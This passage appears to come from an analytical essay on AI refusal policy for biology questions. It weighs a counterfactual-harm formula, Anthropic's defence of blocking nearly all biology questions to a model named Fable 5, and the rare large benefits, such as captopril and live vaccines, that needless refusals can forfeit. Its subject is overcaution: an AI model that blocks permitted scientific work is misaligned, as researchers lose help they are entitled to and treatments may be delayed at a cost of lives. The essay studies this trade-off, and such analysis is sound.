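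It is usually better to examine the estimates before capping anything. The formula counts only harm that refusing would prevent, so if 99% of attackers could get the same help elsewhere, k falls by a factor of 100. Anthropic defended its initial block on almost all biology questions to Fable 5 by saying that the model could give attackers capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. It also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. Outside experts can test the claim about the model's capabilities, but the choice of a cap is hard to test.

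Blocking a subject can also prevent improbable but enormous benefits. Anthropic notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and that making live vaccines requires growing the germs they protect against. A filter might reasonably flag questions about either. If one blocked question in a trillion would have led to a treatment that saved a million lives, the average harm of a needless refusal would double, and so would the threshold. A company that counts the worst attack in full must therefore also count the best discovery in full. Most blocked research would probably be delayed, not abandoned, but if a drug would save 12,000 people a year, a month's delay would still lead to about 1,000 deaths.
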